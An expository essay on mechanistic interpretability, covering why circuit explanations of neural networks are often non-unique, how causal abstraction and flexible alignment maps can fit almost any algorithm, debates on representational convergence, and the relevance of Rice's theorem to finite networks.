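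The first strategy produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The second strategy was tried with only two formulas. Both passed, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network's neurons.

Another network of the same size had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. One of those circuits had 24 interpretations. In half of them, one neuron computes "not both" and its neighbour computes "neither", and in the other half the functions are swapped. The two halves differ only in their cut-offs. For the first neuron, a cut-off of −0.003 gives "not both" and a cut-off of 0.321 gives "neither".

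Méloux and colleagues also tested 56 formulas for exclusive-or on this network, and four passed. All four are built from "A or B" and "A and B". Two differ only in that 0 and 1 are swapped at the intermediate gates, and the other two add a step that doesn't change the output. The formula that uses "A and not B" did not pass, so the interventions did rule out a real alternative in this case. But they did not show where the network computes "A or B", because two neurons fitted equally well.

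The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This gives some reason to hope that learning many tasks, as language models do, leaves a network with fewer possible explanations.

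Méloux and colleagues warn that their networks differ drastically from language models and that the problem may not carry over, but they think anyone who expects it to disappear should explain why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They couldn't search the earlier layers, so this result extends to the whole network only if those layers contain at least one valid circuit.

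### Circuits in language models

Finding two good circuits for the same task is enough to show that neither is unique, even though nobody can list all the circuits in a language model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two in GPT-2 using a standard test, in which the model should complete a sentence such as "John and Mary visited a shop, and John handed a drink to" with "Mary". They searched for a set of connections that could do the task with all the others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1 per cent of the distinct connections across both. Both preferred the correct name every time. The circuits from twenty searches with the penalty had just 11 connections in common, and those from twenty searches without it had 20.

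Chen and colleagues also prove that such circuits should be expected if each connection makes its own contribution to the output and these contributions roughly add up. There are so many possible sets of connections that some with little overlap must have nearly the same total. If the model scores the right answer above the others by a clear margin, the small difference between the totals doesn't change its answer.

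The theorem shows that these sets exist, but not that the model relies on each of them when it runs normally. Chen and colleagues think it does, and they contrast their circuits with the backup components found in earlier research, which take over only after the main ones are damaged. But their search selected circuits that work when everything else is switched off, which is far from normal operation. Their case that the model normally relies on each circuit is therefore weaker than the demonstration that several circuits can do the task.

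The circuit found can also depend on the search method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two standard methods to five models and six tasks. For circuits built from whole components, such as attention heads, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23 per cent, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56 per cent. With that method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

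Circuits built from single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from one example to the next. Typically, only about 4 per cent of the neurons in one example's circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half of the examples. For whole components, the figure was 78 or 89 per cent, depending on the method.

Even inside a language model, a group of neurons can be small enough to test exhaustively. In one essay, removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer. This prompted Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, to ask how many neurons such a change needs. The study used small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and questions that take two steps to answer. For example, "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires working out that the main character is Simba before answering "Scar".

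For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those they had when the model answered the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", to the correct one. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the model's preference had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference. This happened in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

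Such alternatives seemed to be more common when the model was less confident, which Yavuz measured as a smaller gap between its scores for the two answers. There were separate sufficient subsets in 13 of 15 cases when the gap was below 4, compared with 4 of 13 when it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing results from one model, and calls the finding exploratory. But it makes sense, because many different small changes can switch a model's answer when its two scores are already close. If so, the number of alternatives partly reflects how close the model was to changing its answer, and not just how the computation is distributed among the neurons. Yavuz also searched only 12 selected neurons, so there may be alternatives outside that group.

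In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. The 12 neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed whatever the question was, rather than information about the city, because replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect.

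### From a circuit to a regulatory statement

These differences could matter outside research, because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document each system's general logic. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts who used circuits to do this would file the same statement.

Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the same task of choosing between names, and varied seven choices that an analyst has to make:

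- the objective that guides the search
- the way of switching connections off
- the altered text that supplies replacement activations
- the measure of how well a circuit performs
- the rule that sets the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and on few or many components.

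Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two of these picked at random led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41 per cent) attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers, and the next (28 per cent) to a few components, mainly in late layers. Mahale proposed that a statement should be fit to file only if at least 80 per cent of defensible analyses agree on it, and no statement reached that level. Making every analyst use the same performance measure reduced disagreement only to 59.4 per cent. Even when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, 27.1 per cent of pairs differed on the layers.

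The headline figure probably overstates the problem for careful analysts. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and these got about half of the examples right, so an auditor could reasonably reject them before comparing any statements. Among circuits with 500 to 2,000 connections, however, between 43 and 57 per cent of pairs still led to different statements. All the circuits with 5,000 connections or more led to the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size, so their agreement means little. Mahale tested one model on one task and makes no claim about larger models.

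### When several circuits are all correct

When a network has several ways of doing the same thing, different circuits may each be a correct partial description of it. A circuit that shows only one of those ways is incomplete, but it can still describe a mechanism the network uses.

The best evidence for this comes from Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used a copying task. A model sees five words followed by a sixth, then some filler, then the first five words again, and has to produce the sixth. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed set as a control. They searched for a circuit three times under each of these five conditions in five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

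In the largest model, three searches with words from the same band found circuits that shared only 21 to 27 per cent of their connections. Yet the circuits were practically interchangeable, since across the models a circuit's accuracy on another search's examples averaged between 99.0 and 101.7 per cent of its accuracy on its own. Connections that appeared for only one band of words also improved accuracy on the other bands almost as much as on that band.

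The connections that appeared under at least three of the five conditions were enough to match the full circuits almost exactly in every model except the smallest. This shared core contained most of the attention heads already known to work together to continue a repeated pattern. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to follow two different rules and checked that their tests could detect a real difference in mechanism.

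Redundancy would also explain a puzzling result from Chen and colleagues, who found a circuit of three connections that chose the right name 86.7 per cent of the time on its own. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. The model therefore needs at least two of the three connections, but no single one is essential. This redundancy can be described, though a diagram of "the circuit" can't show it.

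Mahale doubts that redundancy accounts for everything. Interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same examples, but Mahale's circuits did so hardly more often than chance would predict. However, many of those circuits performed badly. The best were right about 95 per cent of the time, so for them the test depends almost entirely on whether they make the same few mistakes. The redundancy explanation therefore looks right for good circuits on a simple copying task, but is unproven for more complicated behaviour.

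It also can't explain the neuron that computes either "not both" or "neither", because there the two interpretations differ on what a single neuron does.

### Stricter tests

Some explanations pass only because the tests are lenient. Most of the circuits that Chen and colleagues found only had to score one name above another. When they used a different search method and required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap between any two circuits rose from 6.4 to 34 per cent. Bayat Makou and colleagues point to another kind of leniency, in which many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any one of them. In the largest Pythia model, this practice raised the apparent accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points.

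*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses methods from neural network verification to prove that a circuit stays faithful over a continuous range of inputs and replacement activations, rather than only on the samples tested. It also guarantees that the circuit is minimal in one of several senses. But a network can have more than one minimal circuit for the same behavior. If two connections carry the same signal and either is enough, each belongs to a minimal circuit that leaves out the other.

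Preferring the smallest circuit would sometimes single out one, but Méloux and colleagues ask why an extra neuron should count against an otherwise equally good explanation. They place more hope in a full causal abstraction, which has to account for all of a network's internal states and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. The swap test they used doesn't require this. But the more detail an explanation has to include, the closer it comes to being a copy of the network, and the purpose was to find something simpler.

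### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Another response is to stop looking for the one correct description and ask only whether two models work in the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can test this without writing down either interpretation.

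Sun and Toneva first make variants of each model by changing only components outside its circuit, so the variants should work in the same way as the original. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other model, measuring resemblance by how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. If the model's own variant is closer only about half the time, the score is near 1 and the two models count as equivalent. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

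To check the method, they wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. They turned each algorithm into 100 different networks. Networks that shared an algorithm scored high with one another. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms. On the task of choosing between names, GPT-2 models scored high with one another, and so did Pythia models, but the average between the two families was 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

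The method avoids a many-to-many relationship between circuits and algorithms by comparing whole sets of implementations. But to make the variants, researchers need to know which components lie outside the circuit, and for the language models Sun and Toneva took this from the earlier studies. If those circuits left out a redundant path, some variants might work differently from the original. The definition also has to limit how a network's states can be matched to an algorithm's variables, because without limits almost any network would implement any algorithm. Researchers also can't tell from a high score what the shared algorithm is, though this may not matter to someone who already understands a small model and wants to know whether a larger one works the same way.

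### What perfect tools would leave open

Some of the variety comes from flawed search methods. Chen and colleagues report that one popular method finds different circuits if it visits the attention heads in a different order, even though the order is arbitrary. But Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively and still found many explanations, so better search methods would not remove all of the variety.

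Redundancy would remain even with a perfect tool, because it is a fact about the network. The tool could describe it completely by listing every circuit that is enough for the behaviour and every combination of removals that stops the behaviour. There would be only one correct list, though it might be very long.

Several answers could also remain because the question itself is imprecise. Someone who has all the weights has the whole network, so two different networks can never provide the same evidence. The weights therefore determine the answer to any well-defined question about the network's computation, by the test for recoverability. If two algorithms still pass every test, the tests haven't defined "the algorithm" precisely enough to single one out. The loop that could run upwards or downwards raised the same problem.

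The neuron with two cut-offs, for example, has its highest activation when both inputs are 0, a lower one when one input is 1, and its lowest when both are. That description is complete, and it fits both "not both" and "neither". A researcher who wants to describe the neuron as a single logic gate has to choose a cut-off. Looking at how later neurons use the activation might sometimes settle the choice, but in this circuit both interpretations were consistent with the later layers. Better tools would not settle it either, because no fact about the neuron is missing. The choice is therefore indeterminate rather than unknown, at least until someone gives a reason for a stricter definition.

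Even if there is no single circuit for a behaviour, the network's weights determine the effect of any intervention, so two exact explanations that both cover an intervention must agree on its result. When a developer asks whether removing a component will stop the behaviour, there is therefore one correct answer.

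## When any structure can be read into a network

Every explanation of a network depends on a mapping from the network's states to the parts of the explanation. Anyone who claims that a network compares two inputs, for example, has to say which activations count as "same" and which as "different". If the mapping can be anything, almost every explanation will fit. Philosophers ran into this problem long before there were networks to interpret, in two disputes, one about what physics tells us and the other about whether a rock can compute.

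### Newman's objection to Russell

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know the physical world only through its effects on our senses, so we can know its structure but not what it is like in itself. On this view, we learn from physics that physical things stand in some relations or other that form a certain pattern. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman replied in 1928 that knowing this much means knowing hardly anything about the world beyond how many things it contains.

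Suppose someone says that a closed box holds four objects and that some relation links them in a chain. In mathematics, a relation is any set of ordered pairs. If the box contains a spoon, a coin, a key and a stamp, then the pairs (spoon, coin), (coin, key) and (key, stamp) make up a relation that forms a chain. Four objects give 16 ordered pairs, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, relations among them, including every pattern that four objects could have. The claim about the chain is therefore true of any four objects. It becomes informative if the speaker names the relation, for example by saying that each object is heavier than the next, but then the speaker knows more than structure.

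Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman, explaining that he had always assumed some relations in space and time connect physical things with our perceptions. That assumption limits which relations count, as does Lewis's preference for natural properties.

### Putnam's rock

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. A rock is always warming, cooling and absorbing light, so its exact physical state is different each minute. Call four successive states p₁ to p₄, and map them onto the states of a two-bit counter:

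| Time | Rock | Counter | Counter running backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | p₁ | 00 | 11 |
| 12:01 | p₂ | 01 | 10 |
| 12:02 | p₃ | 10 | 01 |
| 12:03 | p₄ | 11 | 00 |

The rock counts up from 0 to 3 under the first mapping and down under the second. For a longer run, we can also map p₅ onto 00, and so on.

Chalmers replied in 1996 that an implementation must also match the computation in cases that never happen. If someone forced a real counter from 00 straight to 10, it would go to 11 next. The mapping for the rock includes only the states the rock actually passed through, so it doesn't cover what would have happened if the rock had been slightly warmer at noon.

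Chalmers saw that this requirement was not enough by itself. An object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it gets the unrealised cases right for any automaton that takes no inputs. The clock produces a dependable series of states, and each dial setting produces a different series, which we can map onto a different run of the automaton. Chalmers therefore also required each part of the automaton to correspond to a separate part of the object. A two-bit counter, for example, has a left bit and a right bit, and changing the right bit alone turns 00 into 01. In the rock, p₁ and p₃ both count as "right bit 0", but no part of the rock holds that bit, so it cannot be changed alone.

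### Causal abstraction

Interpretability researchers use a similar requirement. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defends this as an account of what it takes to implement a computation. Its main example is a task with two pairs of objects, in which the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. The proposed algorithm has two variables, B₁ for whether the first pair matches and B₂ for whether the second does, and answers yes when they are equal.

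To test whether a network implements this algorithm, researchers use the kind of swap that Méloux and colleagues made in their exclusive-or networks.

1. They choose a place in the network for B₁ and a way of reading it. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues describe, two neurons hold max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are numbers for the first two objects. Both neurons are zero if the objects match, and otherwise just one is positive. So B₁ is "same" when the two neurons are equal.
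2. They run the network on a *base* input, such as circle, circle, square, square. The right answer is yes.
3. They run it on a *source* input, such as circle, triangle, square, square, and record the two neurons.
4. They run the base input again, but overwrite the two neurons with the recorded values. This is an interchange intervention.
5. They make the same change in the algorithm. B₁ becomes "different", B₂ stays "same", and the answer becomes no. The network's answer should change to no as well.

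Let τ be the map from network states to algorithm states, and let ω(i) be the change in the algorithm that corresponds to an intervention i on the network. The requirement is then

τ(network's state after i) = algorithm's state after ω(i)

for every intervention i that the test covers.

Trained networks rarely store a variable in a few dedicated neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. They overwrite some of these numbers, convert the list back to activations with φ⁻¹, and run the rest of the network. Distributed alignment search trains φ so that the network's output matches the algorithm's as often as possible. In a network trained on the task with two pairs, researchers could not find B₁ and B₂ in any grouping of the neurons, but rotating the activations was enough to reveal them.

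Alignment maps weaken Chalmers's requirement that parts match parts, because a variable no longer needs its own part of the network. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit with two components, where one computes whether the first pair of objects matches and the other computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No component computes whether the second pair matches, but if we define B₂ as "the two components agree", it always has the right value. To set B₁ to "different", we have to overwrite one component and rewire the other so that it ignores the first pair. Although the interventions match, it is doubtful whether this circuit really uses the algorithm.

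### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
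- The network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

The theorem covers interventions that use values some input could produce, as in the steps above. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer (the usual design for language models) with random weights and exact arithmetic. They admit that the third assumption can fail in theory.

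To see why the theorem is true, suppose we want to find a variable V that the network never computes. Since each input produces different activations, φ can act as a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activations, puts the value V would have in one position on the new list, and puts everything else in the other positions. After an interchange intervention, the list combines V from the source with the rest from the base. If no input produces that combination, we can choose φ⁻¹ to map it to unused activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. As with Newman's four objects, the construction only requires enough distinct things to map.

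This is why adding interventions doesn't by itself remove the problem. Unrealised cases are a hard test for the rock because the mapping is fixed before anyone asks what the rock would have done. Here, however, the map used to read V also determines which physical change counts as changing V. Another intervention therefore just adds a row to the lookup table, and the explanation can't fail on it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is.

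The theorem does not guarantee that training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could. On the task with two pairs, linear maps did much worse in a small network's third layer than in its earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the third layer no longer held the variables in usable form. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers vanished. The most flexible map also reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on interchange interventions in a network with random weights.

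They then tested Pythia language models on completing a sentence with the right one of two names. The algorithm's one variable was the order in which the names appeared. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task, yet a non-linear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, whose weights were random. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map aligned the algorithm with it nearly perfectly from the start.

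These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. They are possible because the accuracy score counts only the network's answers after an intervention. A flexible enough map can work out the answer itself and then set the activations that make the network produce it. The maps still failed for some algorithms. For one that copied the first object, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent under every kind of map, probably because the trained maps were not flexible enough.

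Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is vacuous without an assumption about how networks store information. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a contrived map, because the map gives an analyst complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they don't think every such implementation is explanatory. Both groups agree that a useful explanation needs a restricted map, and disagree only about whether to include the restriction in the definition of "implements".

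### Linear maps

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, which rotate, stretch or skew the activations. This restriction rests on the hypothesis that networks store concepts along straight directions. In the experiments with names, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's performance did, as one would hope if the maps show what the network has learned. Sutter and colleagues found this pattern suggestive but could not say precisely why it should count as evidence.

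The hypothesis has exceptions. Small recurrent networks can store a sequence by using the size of a number to indicate each item's position, and language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. As of 2025, however, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly.

A more serious problem is that linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Let g be its value, and let n be the model's activation along a direction that makes the next verb plural when positive and singular when negative. With illustrative numbers, the trick works like this:

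| | g | n | g + n | g − n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| "The woman" | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| "The man", with g + n from "The woman" | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If an analyst treats g + n as a single variable and copies its value from the second sentence to the first, n changes from −1 to 1 and the verb becomes plural. The model then seems to follow a rule that women take plural verbs, although gender never affects its verbs.

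The paper proves that an invertible linear map can produce this illusion whenever one direction separates the inputs, another steers the output, and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart compared with the spread within each. A similar theorem with stricter assumptions covers rotations. In one experiment, a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates found the rule about women and plural verbs in a billion-parameter Pythia model.

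Another experiment tested a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. For "27 and 64", copying "no carry" from another sum should change the answer from 91 to 81, and the map made this work in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. But removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1 per cent. If the model carried its 1s in those two dimensions, it should have got many more sums wrong, although, as *Parasite Features* acknowledges, models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

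Analysts can choose to look only at directions, which is reasonable when there is evidence that the network stores the concept that way. But whether the network uses a particular direction is a fact about the network, so analysts still have to check that it uses the direction they find with the map.

### Simplicity and fixed maps

Another proposal is to accept the simplest map that works. The experiments with names offer some support for this, since simpler non-linear maps became sufficient as training progressed. But a very simple map may be less accurate than a slightly more complex one, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. Researchers who trained probes never settled the same question. The two-coordinate adjustment in the addition experiment also shows that a misleading map can be simple. And, as with rival translations, which map counts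 as simplest depends on the language the analyst chooses to describe the maps.

An analyst can remove the freedom altogether by fixing the map in advance, so that it can't learn the task through training. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) does this by simplifying a network and reading its variables directly from the activations that remain. But a map fixed this way will miss variables spread across many neurons, like those that appeared only after a rotation.

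Even with a fixed map, researchers have to decide how finely to divide the network. Larger sparse autoencoders often split one feature into several narrower ones, and researchers have no agreed way to choose between the results. Williams and colleagues doubt that a single correct division exists. They think interpretability researchers should choose a division that suits their purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception, just as biologists study molecules, cells and organs without asking which is the true level.

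### Tests on new cases

A lookup table shouldn't work on inputs it doesn't contain, so a natural safeguard is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. A map that had found a real variable for the order of the names should have worked on new ones too.

Geiger and colleagues think this is what makes an explanation worth having. If a child succeeds on pairs of shapes and faces because she checks whether each pair matches, she should also succeed on pairs of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. They cite Jing Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict whether a language model would do well on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

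The analyst alone chooses the new cases, and that choice determines how demanding the test is. The result also depends on the network and on how the analyst trained the map. The non-linear maps passed on new examples that resembled their training examples, and failed only when the names changed. The spurious rule about gender also worked on sentences that the researchers had held back, because the unused direction separates men and women in new sentences just as well as in the original ones. Success on new cases is good evidence that a map depends on something regular in the network, but the network may not use that regularity for the task.

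### Assumptions about the source of the data

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that studies when hidden causes can be recovered from data. Researchers usually assume that some real variables c, such as the topic and sentiment of a text, produce the observations x through an unknown function g. They try to recover c by finding g⁻¹, though the order and scale of the variables may remain unknown.

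Without further assumptions, data can't identify the hidden variables that produced it. Suppose two hidden quantities are independent and follow the same bell curve. Rotating them by any angle gives two new quantities that are also independent and follow that bell curve, so no amount of data could show which pair is the original. Joshi and colleagues explain that the usual remedy is data from situations where some of the hidden variables have been changed. One of their examples, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. A theorem guarantees that it recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it can't separate them.

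Unlike a preference for simple maps, these assumptions are true or false regardless of the analyst. But they are mostly about where the data came from, and the analyst can seldom check all of them. They also fit a network imperfectly, because the theorems assume that a true set of human concepts generated the data. Joshi and colleagues point out that interpretability has no list of such concepts to check against. A network may have divided up its training data in a way that people have no words for.

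### Concepts that translate between minds

In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell ask how people can share concepts without seeing inside each other's heads. They start from the fact that children can learn a word from a few examples. If a child's view of a scene contained a million bits, there would be 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort all possible scenes into those that fit a word and those that don't. Picking out one of them would take 2^1,000,000 bits of information, far more than a child could receive. Children must therefore consider only a tiny fraction of the possible meanings.

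Wentworth and Lorell suggest that words often pick out clusters of similar things. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who each sort the same kind of data into clusters, and give three conditions under which their clusters will correspond:

- Alice and Bob expect the same new data.
- For each of them, knowing a thing's cluster makes its features independent of one another (*mediation*).
- For each of them, the cluster can still be inferred if any one feature is missing (*redundancy*).

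A variable that meets the last two conditions is called a *natural latent*. If all three conditions hold, someone who knows Alice's label for a thing can work out Bob's, even if the two learners use completely different methods.

Wentworth and Lorell tried this on a standard set of measurements of about 150 iris flowers, running one clustering program twice from different starting points. Each run's labels carried about 1.57 bits of information. The theory implied that knowing one run's label should leave at most 0.37 or 0.44 bits of uncertainty about the other's, depending on the direction, and the actual figure was 0.22. The test was easy because the program assumes that features are independent within each cluster, so mediation held automatically. They also don't yet know how to handle learners whose expectations differ slightly, as a person's and a network's surely do.

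The conditions also depend on how one divides the data into features. Alice and Bob both used four measurements of each flower, and the theorem would not have applied if Bob had used other combinations of them. Wentworth and Lorell recognise this and propose dividing the world into what happens at each place and time, on the assumption that all minds agree about which things are near each other. Given such a division, whether a variable is a natural latent depends only on the data and the learner's model of it. The division itself is still a choice, unless Wentworth and Lorell are right that every mind shares it.

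### Convergence between networks

If separately trained networks arrived at the same internal organisation, an analyst would have a reason to prefer maps consistent with it. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks are becoming more alike in their internal organisation as they improve, even when some learn from images and others from text.

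In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that much of the apparent convergence could come from how researchers measured it. Common similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated networks, and they rise as networks get wider. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives two networks with 30 layers each 900 chances of a high score, and deeper networks more. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the data so that images no longer matched their captions, then counting only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

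After this correction, the trend in measures of overall similarity largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which items they placed close together, but not in the distances between them. For example, if an image network places a picture of a dog close to certain other pictures, a language network tends to place the dog's caption close to the captions of those pictures.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the correction may have removed too much. For one family of language models, correcting the best match over all layers turned a rising trend with model size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction, so they consider overall convergence an open question. They also examined *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which reported large-scale agreement based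 on comparing the shortest set of links that joins all the items in each network. About 88 per cent of the links that two networks shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so most of this agreement was local too.

The agreement about neighbours isn't empty in Newman's sense, because researchers decide in advance which picture goes with which caption and what counts as near, so two networks could easily fail to agree. But the agreement doesn't show that the networks have found the world's own divisions. They learn from photographs and texts, and may agree because of what people chose to photograph and describe. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that without an account of what fixes a representation's content, researchers may mistake a chance correlation for a real representation. How far two networks agree on a given measure is a fact about them and their training, but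 Shi and colleagues show that whether networks count as converging depends on the measure.

### Structure as a source of content

Some philosophers think that matching structure can help determine what a state represents, as well as guide the choice of a map. A street plan represents a city partly because the distances between marks on the paper match the distances between places. Newman's objection seems to refute a simple version of this view. If any relation counts, the plan matches every collection that has enough things in it, and so represents them all equally.

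Nicholas Shea argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that only relations the system uses can count as representing something. Certain cells in a rat's brain each fire when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. The rat uses these connections to plan routes, so their match with the layout of its surroundings helps to explain how it gets home. Countless other relations among the same cells match other things, but the rat doesn't use them. The same requirement excludes the gender neuron, since the language model never uses it to choose a verb. Whether a system uses a relation is a fact about the system, and researchers can investigate it with interventions, provided they don't use a flexible map to define what counts as an intervention.

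Even if a system uses a structure, there can still be more than one way to map that structure onto it. For example, some language models use a circle for the days of the week. If each point on the circle stands for a day and the model moves one step round to find the next day, we can shift all seven labels by one place and the pattern still holds, so there are seven ways to label the points. Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, and using causal role to interpret only the states in between. If the word "Monday" activates one of the points, and "Monday" already means Monday, the steps round the circle determine which days the other six points stand for.

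## Questions that no algorithm, or no fast one, can answer

Even when a network's weights determine the answer to a question, such as whether any input would make the network print a password, people may be unable to work it out. Computability theory studies which questions an algorithm can answer at all, and complexity theory studies how the time an algorithm needs grows with the size of the problem. Rice's theorem, the best-known theorem that people apply to interpretability, comes from computability theory and is less relevant to real networks than it seems.

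### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

No algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This result goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. If an algorithm H could tell, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p would stop if it received its own text as input. D then runs forever if p would stop, and stops if p would run forever. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong about D, so H can't exist.

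Henry Rice generalised this in 1953. Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program does, meaning which output it gives for each input, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, as with printing the password for at least one input, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has the property.

To prove this for the password, suppose an algorithm R could do it. Given any program p and input x, we write a new program N that runs p on x without showing any of its output, and then prints the password. N prints the password if p stops on x, and prints nothing otherwise. We could then find out whether p stops on x by applying R to N, which would solve the halting problem. The same proof works for other properties if N, after running p, imitates a program that has the property instead of printing the password. This assumes that a program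 with no output lacks the property. If such a program has the property, we can run the proof on the opposite property, since an algorithm that detects one also detects the other.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it doesn't imply that any particular program is impossible to analyze. It also doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop, which are often easy to answer.

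### Finite networks

Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to a network that stores each number with a fixed number of digits and accepts inputs up to a fixed length. Such a network always finishes its calculation and has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle we could answer any question about its behaviour by running it on every input.

This remains true if the network writes text and reads it back. Suppose it reads only the last 1,000 tokens and always adds the most probable next token. Those 1,000 tokens then determine everything it will do. Because there are finitely many ways to fill the 1,000 positions, the network must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. We could find out which by running it until it stops or repeats a state.

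Testing every input would take far too long to be useful. With 50,000 possible tokens in each of 1,000 positions, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe were a computer that tested 10²⁰ inputs a second, together they would test fewer than 10¹¹⁸ in ten billion years. An algorithm is therefore of practical use here only if it is much faster than testing every input.

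### When undecidability returns

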